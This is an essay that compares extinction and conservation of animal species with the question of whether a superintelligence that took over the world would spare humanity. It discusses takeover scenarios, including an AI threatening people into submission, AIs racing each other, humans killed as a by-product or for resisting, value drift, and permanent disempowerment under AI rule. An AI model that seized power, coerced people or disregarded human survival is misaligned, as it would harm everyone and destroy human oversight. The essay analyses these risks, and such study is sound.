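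But people do much of this harm even though they understand what the animals want. The biologists who shoot barred owls to protect spotted owls know that a barred owl would rather live. They shoot it because they give its wishes little weight, and they would probably still shoot it if it could talk. A superintelligence might work out what people want without asking, so our telling it would add little to what it already knew.

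Humans have also overridden the stated wishes of other humans. From the nineteenth century until the 1990s, Canada's residential schools separated about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families and tried to replace their languages and religions. Many parents objected, and many of the officials and clergy believed they were helping. The schools were an attempt to preserve people in an altered form, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction better than any example involving parasites.

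The ability of residential school survivors to speak did matter in the long run. They testified and sued, and the Canadian government apologised in 2008. But most people in their society already thought it wrong to take children from loving parents, and its courts could order the government to pay. People living under a superintelligence could testify just as clearly, but they would have no court to turn to, and a skilful enough AI could persuade them to ask for the changes it planned to make.

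## Why species die out when saving them is cheap

Most species that have died out did so while many people would have preferred to keep them, and often for lack of sums that a government would hardly notice. Few died out because people set out to eradicate them, as they tried to do with the screwworm. These losses are a problem for premise 4, which says that an agent with slight concern will give up the little that preservation requires. Humans have the concern and frequently don't provide the money. Whether a superintelligence would fail in the same way depends on why humans fail.

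### What the Red List shows

The latest Red List, published on 3 December 2026, classes 50,633 of 180,090 species as threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Artensterben's *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025) puts the October 2025 figure at 48,646 of 172,620. The number of threatened species rose by almost 2,000 in 14 months, mainly because assessors had examined more species. The threatened share barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.1 per cent.

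Assessors usually declare a species extinct long after it has gone. Artensterben's *2026* (2026) lists 15 animals declared extinct in July: six Australian marsupials, four fish, four snails and a moth. The brush-tailed bettong, a small relative of the kangaroos, had left no trace since the 1920s, and the moth is known only from one specimen caught in the Azores in 1903. The slender-billed curlew joined the list in 2025, thirty years after the last sighting in Morocco, as Down To Earth reports. Assessors have reason to be slow, as the July update also took a Californian horsefly off the extinct list after somebody found it alive in 2023. Because of this delay, new declarations are poor evidence of how well people protect species today.

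Some of these animals died out before scientists had described them, so nobody could have set out to save them. The little bettong may have survived until about 1960, but biologists only described it in 2025, from old bones and mummified remains. It was added to the Red List as extinct a year later.

A superintelligence wouldn't have this kind of ignorance about humans. Developers train today's models largely on what people have written, and an AI able to take over the world would know far more about humans than anyone ever knew about the little bettong.

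### Evidence that conservation works

If rescues usually failed for technical reasons, extinctions would show only that the work was harder than it looked. Two large studies suggest otherwise.

Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, asked experts about species that had come close to dying out. For each one, the experts estimated how likely it was that conservation had prevented its extinction. From 1993, when the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect, to 2020, conservation appears to have saved 21 to 32 birds and 7 to 16 mammals, including Przewalski's horse. Ten birds and five mammals did die out in those years, or probably did. Without conservation, the number of extinctions would have been between

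15 + 28 = 43 and 15 + 48 = 63,

which is 2.9 to 4.2 times as many. People who know a rare species well have often spent years trying to save it, so they may overrate what the effort achieved.

*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) relied less on judgement. It covered 186 studies containing 665 trials that compared outcomes with and without conservation. In about two-thirds of the trials, conservation either improved matters or slowed the decline. In one of the failures, seahorses became scarcer inside marine reserves in Australia because the reserves also protected the octopuses that eat them. Projects that set up a comparison may be better run than most, so the success rate for conservation in general could be lower.

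Individual recoveries are further evidence of this. The numbat, a striped Australian marsupial that eats termites, was down to about 300 animals in the late 1970s. After decades of killing foxes and cats, fencing reserves and breeding numbats at Perth Zoo, there are now 2,000 to 3,000, although Artensterben notes that they occupy only about 0.04 per cent of their old range. The Arabian oryx went extinct in the wild in the 1970s. More than 1,200 adults now live in the wild, and in December the Red List stopped classing the species as threatened.

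Going by McCarthy's 2012 figures, people were spending about an eighth of what was needed to protect threatened birds. Conservation tends to work when people do it, so much of the failure must come from people doing too little, acting too late, or being unable to stop others from causing the damage.

### Money for the animals people like

In surveys, people offer more to save large, appealing animals, and actual conservation spending follows a similar pattern. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) covers about 14,600 conservation projects funded between 1992 and 2016, worth a total of $1.963 billion. Vertebrates received 82.9 per cent of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6 per cent each, and fungi and algae together less than 0.2 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of species known to be threatened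 received any money, while 29 per cent of all the funding went to species in the Red List's safest category.

Appeal can't explain all of this. An elephant needs far more land than a beetle, so even a donor who valued them equally would spend more on the elephant. The sample is also small. It averages

$1.963 billion / 25 ≈ $79 million

a year, about a thousandth of what the OECD counted as world spending on biodiversity in 2015–17. Most of that larger sum goes to places rather than to named species, and a reserve that a government created for its tigers shelters the beetles too. But tigers don't live everywhere that beetles do.

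Some species that receive little attention are doing very badly. In December, assessors published their first worldwide review of freshwater mussels and snails, covering 5,586 species. Tierwelt reports that 44 per cent are threatened and 4 per cent already extinct, ten times the share for other freshwater animals. Many of these species live in only one spring or lake, so they would be vulnerable even if people cared about them a great deal. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in a warm lake in Romania, which almost dried up in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater. Biologists had collected some snails but failed to breed them, and the last one died in 2016.

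A superintelligence is unlikely to overlook humans the way humans overlook an obscure snail. An AI that learned from human writing would have read about people on almost every page, and even the pages about snails would have been written by people interested in snails. If it had various slight preferences about the things it had read about, many of them should involve humans. This weakens the worry that an AI with a billion minor concerns would never get round to us.

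However, a species can be well known and still unpopular, as rats are. An AI could also neglect some groups of people. Around two billion people don't use the internet, and many more write in languages that supply little of a model's training text. If an AI's concern for people grew out of what it read, it might care more about some people than others, just as donors favor tigers. That wouldn't matter if the AI protected everyone by keeping Earth habitable, but it would if the AI had room for only a few thousand people in shelters and had to choose among them.

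### Acting too late

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a tiny bat that lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean and was common in the 1980s. Biologists recorded its decline from the mid-1990s, and some were recommending captive breeding by 2006. In January 2009 they warned that perhaps 20 bats remained. The government took advice and approved a rescue in July. When the team arrived in August, it found one bat, which it could hear on ultrasonic detectors but couldn't catch. The team last recorded the bat's call on 26 August 2009.

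That same year, conservationists caught enough lizards of the two Christmas Island species to start breeding them, and both species still exist. The bat might have died out in captivity anyway, since nobody had bred it before, but after years of monitoring, nobody got the chance to try breeding it.

Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012), in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, blame the way officials made decisions. They conclude that somebody must have both the authority to act and the responsibility for failing to, and must decide while there is still a choice. Steady declines make this harder than it sounds. A population of 1,000 that shrinks by 30 per cent a year still has 490 members after two years, when an expensive rescue may look premature. After eleven years it has

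1,000 × 0.7¹¹ ≈ 20.

A superintelligence should be much better at this. It could forecast the decline, compare the options and act on its decision within an hour. It would also have less room for error, because an industry that doubled every month could make the planet dangerously hot within a year of reaching today's size. But a few months is a long time for something that thinks quickly, and one that could plan the dismantling of Mercury would almost certainly anticipate the waste heat.

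More troublingly, if an AI society consisted of billions of copies, each with an assigned task and a very slight wish that people should live, every copy might leave saving them to the others. Ryan Greenblatt answered a similar worry about tiny priorities by saying that an AI could assign some copies to the problem. It would have to do so before the climate became lethal, because if it decided to care about humans later, it could save only those it had already sheltered or scanned.

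### Nets set for other fish

The vaquita is a small porpoise found only in the upper Gulf of California, in Mexico. Its estimated population was 567 in 1997 and six to eight in 2024. Scientific American reports that a September 2025 survey by the Mexican government and the conservation group Sea Shepherd put the number at seven to ten, with at least one or two new calves.

The increase may not be real. Experts judge how many different animals the sightings represent, and ORCA's *Tiny calves bring cautious hope for the vaquita* gives only a 67 per cent probability that the animals seen in 2025 numbered between seven and ten. There is no newer count. A voyage in May 2026 was for training local observers, as Sea Shepherd's *The Next Watch* (2026) explains, and researchers were still working on a population estimate from more than 190,000 hours of underwater recordings made in 2025. Carrasco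 (2026), in *Conanp reporta avistamiento de tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas*, reports that the 2026 campaign sighted three vaquitas but that bad weather prevented anyone from photographing them.

Nobody profits from killing vaquitas, but they drown in gillnets, walls of mesh set for shrimp and for a large endangered fish called the totoaba. Traffickers sell the totoaba's swim bladder, mainly in Asia, for enormous profits, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026). SEJ's *Mexico Shrinks Protected Area As Rare Vaquita Porpoise Battles Extinction* (2026) reports that Mexico enforces its gillnet ban in only part of the vaquita's range, and that in October 2026 it cut the area covered by the ban by about 86 per cent, which the government says will help fishermen.

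The vaquita can survive only if most of the harm to it stops. Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues simulated the species' next 50 years, starting from about ten animals, in *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression* (2022).

| Reduction in deaths from gillnets | Simulations in which the vaquita died out |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 80% | 62% |

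The vaquita's genes are evidently not the main obstacle to its survival. Moving vaquitas into captivity to protect them from nets has not worked either. In 2017 a team caught two to keep in a sea pen, released one because it was distressed, and abandoned the plan when the other died within hours.

Stopping the nets would cost little compared with what people in surveys say they would pay to protect rare species. A dollar a year from every American household would total about $130 million, enough to pay each of the few thousand fishermen in those waters tens of thousands of dollars a year to leave the gillnets at home. But paying one crew doesn't stop another from setting nets, and totoaba fetch a higher price as they become rarer. Humanity as a whole would probably give up the shrimp and the swim bladders to keep the vaquita, but individual crews decide where the nets go.

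An AI with effectively all power and no rivals would be in a different position, because it would own the factories whose waste heat threatened people. If it had relative concern for humans, and sparing them took less than the share of its resources it was willing to give up, no one else could overrule it. By-product harm would then kill people only if the AI cared too little, was too impatient, or had absolute rather than relative concern. If several AIs were in charge, one that kept building on Earth could overheat the planet and kill people, however much the others cared about them.

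### When AIs compete

A pause that hardly matters to a lone AI can be ruinous for one with a rival, which is why Paul Christiano thinks conflict between AIs the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Even pauses much shorter than a month are expensive. If two equal AIs double every month and later divide the galaxies by strength, one that pauses alone for *t* months loses

1 − 2 / (1 + 2^*t*)

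of what it would have had.

| Length of pause | Loss to a patient AI with no rivals | Loss to an AI with an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.000000000002% | 0.05% |
| One day | 0.00000000005% | 1.2% |
| One week | 0.0000000003% | 8% |
| One month | 0.0000000015% | 33% |

Giving humans even an hour's consideration would take an AI in this race far more than the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt mean by slight concern.

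Nate Soares told Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead, which would keep any such conflict short. The two men are therefore pessimistic for almost opposite reasons. Soares expects a winner that could easily spare people but wouldn't care to, while Christiano thinks the AIs may well care a little but fears that they couldn't give up the resources to act on it while they were fighting.

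Others argue that competition would change what AIs care about. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies will keep replacing their AIs with more competitive ones, and that selfish AIs will tend to displace considerate ones. An AI with scruples about people would be replaced by one without them, much as a fisherman who gives up gillnets may lose his catch to one who keeps using them.

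Competition would put little pressure on an AI whose slight concern for humans led it only to make small gifts, but a great deal on one that stopped growing to protect the climate. Suppose an AI doubled in size every month but gave a billionth of its growth to humans. After 100 months, it would be smaller than a wholly selfish rival by less than one part in ten million, a difference too small for selection to have much effect. If it instead paused its growth for a month, it would end up half its rival's size.

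Greenblatt replies that an AI can seek power exactly as a selfish AI would, and act on its small concerns only after it has won. If it behaves like its rivals until then, it doesn't fall behind them, and selection doesn't favor them over it. This is a good answer to the claim that competition must eliminate small concerns, at least if the AI can keep its aims stable as it improves itself. But the AI's own factories, or its rival's, might kill the people alive during the contest before it has won and begun to help them.

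Rivals can also agree to stop. Whaling fleets hunted hundreds of thousands of sei whales, mostly between the 1950s and the 1970s, and a country that stopped alone would have left more whales for the others. International bans ended most of the hunting in the 1970s. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* that the number of adults has since risen from about 15,000 to about 45,000. But the fleets stopped when few sei whales were left, so they gave up little. Two AIs that were both slightly concerned about humans would instead have to agree at the start of the race, when each had the most to gain by cheating. They might find it easier to agree than governments do if each could inspect the other's code or watch its factories, but nobody knows whether they could.

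### Deaths during the takeover itself

This assumes that people live long enough for an AI to decide what to do with them. Christiano fears that an AI too weak to be sure of winning might carry out threats to force humans to back down. A slight preference for human survival would then count for little against the AI's risk of losing everything.

People also differ from vaquitas because they can fight back. John Clark Levin expects people to resist industrialisation that would kill them, unless the AI strips humanity of all power almost instantly. Either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them, so resistance could turn an accidental harm into a deliberate one.

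Levin expects few outcomes in between, partly because societies can cope with damage up to a point and then fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep most of the sick alive, but deaths can multiply more than tenfold once these services break down. An army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin also compares takeovers with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the accidents that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers.

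His estimates for superintelligence in general, including cases without a takeover, are as follows.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 per cent of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1 per cent die | 63% |

Counting the first two rows as the takeovers, and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the second, gives

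(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89 per cent,

which matches the share of people he expects a takeover to kill.

The airliner comparison is a loose one, as Levin says himself. Passengers sit in the same metal tube and hit the ground together, whereas people live on every continent and in very different conditions. The Black Death killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europe's population without finishing off the rest. Whaling also had a result that falls in Levin's middle row. The 45,000 adult sei whales alive today are 50 to 70 per cent below the number in 1956, which must therefore have been between

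45,000 / 0.5 = 90,000 and 45,000 / 0.3 = 150,000.

The 15,000 sei whales left in the mid-1970s were only 10 to 17 per cent of the 1956 population. Humans killed at least five-sixths of the species, had the means to kill the rest, and stopped. An AI that began to act on its concern as late as the whaling nations did would leave about a billion people alive. But unlike people, sei whales could not organise against the fleets, so the whalers had no reason to fear the ones they spared.

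## Protection that depends on continued support

Sei whales recovered because governments have kept the whaling bans in force for about fifty years, and the fleets could return if governments lifted the bans. Premise 6 requires a superintelligence's protection of humans to be complete and lasting, but people's protection of other species often lapses. The same government sometimes grants it, withdraws it and grants it again within a decade.

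### Species that never stop needing help

A *conservation-reliant species* would decline again if people stopped managing it. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) defines it as one whose threats people can manage but not eliminate. The paper distinguishes species that need *population management*, such as regular releases of captive-bred animals, from those that need *threat management*, such as yearly predator control.

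Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) concluded that 84 per cent of the species listed under the US Endangered Species Act were conservation-reliant, though Goble and colleagues later specified that the figure covers only listed species with recovery plans. If the figure is typical of rare species elsewhere, Scott's team expects conservation work to overwhelm the people who have to do it. In 2014 the lawyer Daniel Rohlf and two colleagues objected that the definition was too broad. They wanted to reserve the term for species that need direct, continuing help and exclude those that need only laws against harming them, which would lower the share.

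Humans on a habitable Earth would mostly be in Rohlf's second group. They would grow their own food and raise their own children, and would need the AI only to keep its industry from overheating the planet. People in sealed shelters would depend on the AI for air, and uploaded people would depend on it for all their computing time.

### The California condor

The California condor shows how much continuing help a species can need after a successful rescue. Only 22 were alive in 1982. Biologists caught the last wild one in 1987, bred the birds in zoos and began releasing them in 1992. By the end of 2023 there were 561 condors, 344 of them in the wild.

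Condors eat carcasses, and many carcasses contain fragments of lead bullets. A 2012 study led by the toxicologist Myra Finkelstein found that about 20 per cent of California's free-flying condors needed treatment for lead poisoning each year. Field teams trap the birds, test their blood, and give the worst cases a drug that binds the lead. Finkelstein's team concluded that the condor's apparent recovery was due entirely to this kind of intensive care.

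Suppose a population of 350 condors grows by 2 per cent a year with treatment, and that a third of the birds that now receive it would otherwise die. Without treatment, the yearly change would be

2 − (20 / 3) ≈ −4.7 per cent,

and the population would halve in about 14 years.

Estimates of the condor programme's cost in the 2000s ranged from about $2 million to $5 million a year, depending on whose spending they included. Even $5 million is well under a millionth of US output. It comes to about $9,000 for each condor alive in 2023, and funders have to provide it again every year. The programme also has to respond to new threats. In 2023 bird flu killed 21 condors in Arizona and Utah, and biologists began vaccinating the rest.

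Copper bullets would remove most of the need for treatment. California has required hunters to use ammunition without lead since 2019, while Arizona and Utah ask them to do so voluntarily. In January 2017, on the last full day of Barack Obama's presidency, the federal government ordered lead ammunition phased out on its wildlife refuges. The new interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, revoked the order six weeks later, on his first day in office, saying it restricted access for hunters and anglers.

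### The Endangered Species Act in 2026

The Endangered Species Act, passed in 1973, forbids anyone to kill or injure a listed animal and requires federal agencies to avoid jeopardising listed species. Its funding authorisation expired in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017*. Since then, Congress has had to approve funding each year.

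The government made its most sweeping exception on 31 March 2026. The Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials, can exempt projects from the Act, but had previously done so only in 1979 and 1992. Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that the committee has now exempted oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico, including on new leases issued through 2029. Federal biologists had found in 2025 that without precautions this work could jeopardise the survival of the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain.

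Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had said the exemption was necessary for national security, and the Act requires the committee to grant any exemption he finds necessary for that reason. He argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt Gulf production, which would disrupt the armed forces and benefit Russia and Iran, with which the United States was then at war. "We cannot allow our own rules to weaken our standing", he told the committee, which voted unanimously for the exemption in a meeting of about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026).

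In their complaint, Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*, the environmental groups object that Hegseth offered no evidence of a real conflict between whales and oil, only the possibility that a court might one day stop the drilling. Companies had been producing oil while following the precautions. The order does keep some existing measures to avoid or reduce harm to the whales. By 23 November, district judges had dismissed three challenges. In the latest, the judge ruled only that the case belonged in an appeals court (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026), so no court has yet settled whether the exemption is lawful.

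In July the government also changed three general rules. It first removed the definition of "harm", which had included destroying habitat in a way that actually killed or injured wildlife. A logger who killed an owl's chicks by cutting down the trees it nested in could have broken the old rule. The government argues in U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Restores Clear ESA Enforcement* (2026) that the definition went beyond the statute, interfered with private property and punished people for indirect or speculative effects. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) expect the resulting habitat destruction to drive some species extinct. Federal agencies still have a separate duty to avoid destroying critical habitat (Jones, *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection*, 2026), but that is one of the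 duties the Gulf exemption waived.

A week later the government ended automatic protection for species listed as "threatened", the Act's less serious category. Each of these species now needs its own rule to be protected. The government also required officials to weigh economic effects when they designate critical habitat. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that people had used the Act to stop almost any new project. He added in the Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026) that nearly 97 per cent of species ever listed are still listed, and that success should mean taking species off the list.

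Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which had sued to end the automatic rule, makes a better argument for the change. He says landowners gain nothing by helping a species improve from endangered to threatened if the restrictions stay the same. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, replies in ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) that exempting an industry that destroys habitat often means exempting the main threat to a species.

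Burgum's 97 per cent is weak evidence that the Act has failed. If most listed species will always need management, a long stay on the list may mean only that the management is working. Goble and colleagues think officials could delist such species if there were enough assurance that the management would continue. But the government's 2027 budget request includes no discretionary money for the Cooperative Endangered Species Conservation Fund, which supports work by the states, or for four other wildlife accounts, according to Hill Heat's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026).

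The same request appears to raise spending on the Fish and Wildlife Service's main endangered species programme from $277.5 million to $428 million. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service* shows that $178 million of this would come with work transferred from another agency. Without the transfer, the programme would get

428 − 178 = $250 million,

a cut of about 10 per cent. The government's stated reason for the transfer, in Department of the Interior's *Bureau Highlights* (2026), is to streamline permits and make decisions more consistent.

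New listings of protected species have almost stopped. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports three in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973. The group has an interest in the comparison because it is suing over the delay, but the drop is too large to be explained by differences in counting. Lawsuits can also remove protection. The government withdrew its listings of the lesser prairie-chicken in February 2026 to comply with a court order, according to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act Evolving*.

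### Wolves in Switzerland

Protection can also lose support because it has worked. Wolves returned to Switzerland from Italy in the 1990s under strict legal protection. In September 2020 about 52 per cent of voters rejected a law that would have made them easier to shoot. Two years later parliament passed another law allowing preventive culls, and from December 2023 the government let the cantons reduce the country's packs from about 32 to as few as 12.

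Farmers and the government said that the growing packs threatened sheep and the future of alpine grazing. Conservation groups answered that the minimum of 12 packs had no scientific basis and that fences and guard dogs protect sheep better than indiscriminate culls. Swiss voters may have cared about wolves as much in 2023 as in 2020, but there were more wolves, so tolerating them required more of farmers. Preserving people would likewise require more of an AI if their numbers grew or they tried to regain power.

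### Whether an AI would be steadier

American administrations have dropped automatic protection for threatened animals twice in the 51 years since officials adopted it. The first Trump administration ended it, the Biden administration restored it, and the second Trump administration ended it again. These reversals are a poor model of an AI that holds all power, because they happened when elections passed control between people who disagreed, and a superintelligence would not face elections.

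A superintelligence that wants people to survive would also have some reason to preserve that wish, since it can expect more people to die if a later version of it loses the wish. A weak wish gives it only a weak reason, but an AI that copied itself exactly would preserve its weak wishes along with its strong ones. If it redesigned itself instead, it would have to choose which wishes to keep.

The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes in their own and their descendants' values, even minimal concern for humanity "persists indefinitely". Humans would survive and live well, but their small share of resources could never grow.

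The author expects good lives for two reasons. The first is that people make farm animals suffer because they use the animals, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to run their lives badly. The second is that once it had set aside some matter and energy for humans, its technology would let it arrange those resources well with very little extra, only a fraction of what it had set aside. Even a trillionth of the stars an AI could reach would give each of eight billion people about an eighth of a star, which would supply more than two trillion times the power the world economy uses today.

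Under the cap, humans would not have enough matter for any human mind ever to match the strongest AIs. The AI would also make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world, though the author says this need not involve altering anyone's mind. In the comments, the author guesses at a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, and a 1 per cent chance of futures warped against people's wishes. That leaves about 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment.

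How long protection lasts depends more on whether the yearly risk of losing it keeps falling than on how high that risk is. The last column covers the time until roughly the end of the Sun's life.

| Yearly chance that protection ends | Lasts a century | Lasts a million years | Lasts five billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, about the rate for the US rule | 2% | About 0% | About 0% |
| One in 10,000 | 99% | About 0% | About 0% |
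| One in a billion | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the third row, the AI is extremely unlikely to abandon humanity in any given year, but it almost certainly does so before the Sun dies. In the last row, the yearly risk starts much higher but falls quickly enough that the total is only 2 per cent. The post's "indefinitely" makes sense if AIs keep getting better at preserving their values, so that nearly all the danger comes early.

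The history of wolves shows a drawback of fixed values. Governments once paid bounties for dead wolves, and wolves have returned to much of Europe because people's values changed. If an agent with the fixed values of 1900 had taken power, it would have finished exterminating them. An AI that locked in a slight concern for humans would keep that concern from fading, but also from growing.

### How much margin slight concern leaves

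One commenter on the post calls the arrangement "a very fragile equilibrium" because humans die out if the AIs value them slightly less than whatever else could use the same resources, and share real power with the AIs if valued slightly more. The commenter thinks training on human writing will probably lead AIs to value humans in the abstract, but doubts that this will protect particular individuals.

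A one-month delay to spare humanity would lose an AI about 15 trillionths of the resources it could reach. An AI willing to give up 20 trillionths would wait. It would stop waiting if its engineers found that the move into space needed six weeks, because the loss would rise to about 23 trillionths. It would also stop if its concern for humanity fell by a third, lowering the loss it would accept to about 13 trillionths.

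But most of this loss comes at the start. Once the AI has waited and spread to other galaxies, leaving the Sun and Earth alone takes only about one part in 10²¹ of its resources. An AI still willing to give up 20 trillionths would be willing to give up 20 billion times what this requires. Condors, by contrast, need continued treatment because lead turns up in carcasses every year, and a single government can let that treatment lapse. If humanity survived the AI's expansion, the danger of its preservation becoming too great a sacrifice would be remote, at least until the stars began to burn out and every remaining source of energy became more valuable. The post acknowledges that humanity's share would shrink then.

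A large margin gives much less protection if the AI's values drift. Concern could fall to a billionth of its original strength without endangering anyone, but if it fell below zero and became a slight dislike, the AI would gain by removing people. A temporary lapse in concern would also do more damage than a temporary lapse in legal protection. Officials can restore a rule after five years, as the Biden administration did, as long as the species it protected is still alive.

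### Survival at another's pleasure

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks people should object to such a future even if the AI never mistreats them. In *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master*, first published in 2023, he draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. On this view, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is still a slave, because the master could stop him at any time. A friendly superintelligence would have that power over everyone, so Sparrow concludes that it would be humanity's master and that people shouldn't want to be its pets.

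Republicans care about who controls power as well as how predictable it is, so the charge would apply even to a perfectly steady AI that never acted on a whim. People could not vote a superintelligence out, or make it treat them kindly if it were wrong about what was good for them. American conservationists can at least sue, and judges have forced the government to list three species. Even that protection was fragile, since Hegseth gave the lawsuits themselves as the reason for removing the whales' protection.

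The post on permanent disempowerment gives a different answer. It argues that a superintelligence could shape the world while leaving human decisions to humans, just as the laws of physics govern everything people do without coercing them. Sparrow could reply that physics has no intentions. Someone trapped in a valley by mountains is unlucky, but a neighbour who traps them by locking a gate has control over them, even if the neighbour plans to open it.

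The simplest reply to Sparrow is that domination is still better than extinction. Most people would rather live under a kind master than die, and enslaved people have usually gone on wanting to live. Sparrow can accept this, because his argument is about whether to build a friendly superintelligence at all, while people can still choose not to. Extinction becomes the relevant comparison only after a takeover, when that choice is gone.

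The post prefers that option, though it is fairly optimistic about survival. A thousand-year pause on superintelligence would put less than a five-millionth of the reachable galaxies out of range, while permanent disempowerment would deprive humanity of nearly all of them. The post concedes that there is still one argument for haste, because advanced AI might greatly extend the lives of people alive now. An eighty-year-old who values their own future above humanity's could accept everything Sparrow says about masters and still want the AI soon.
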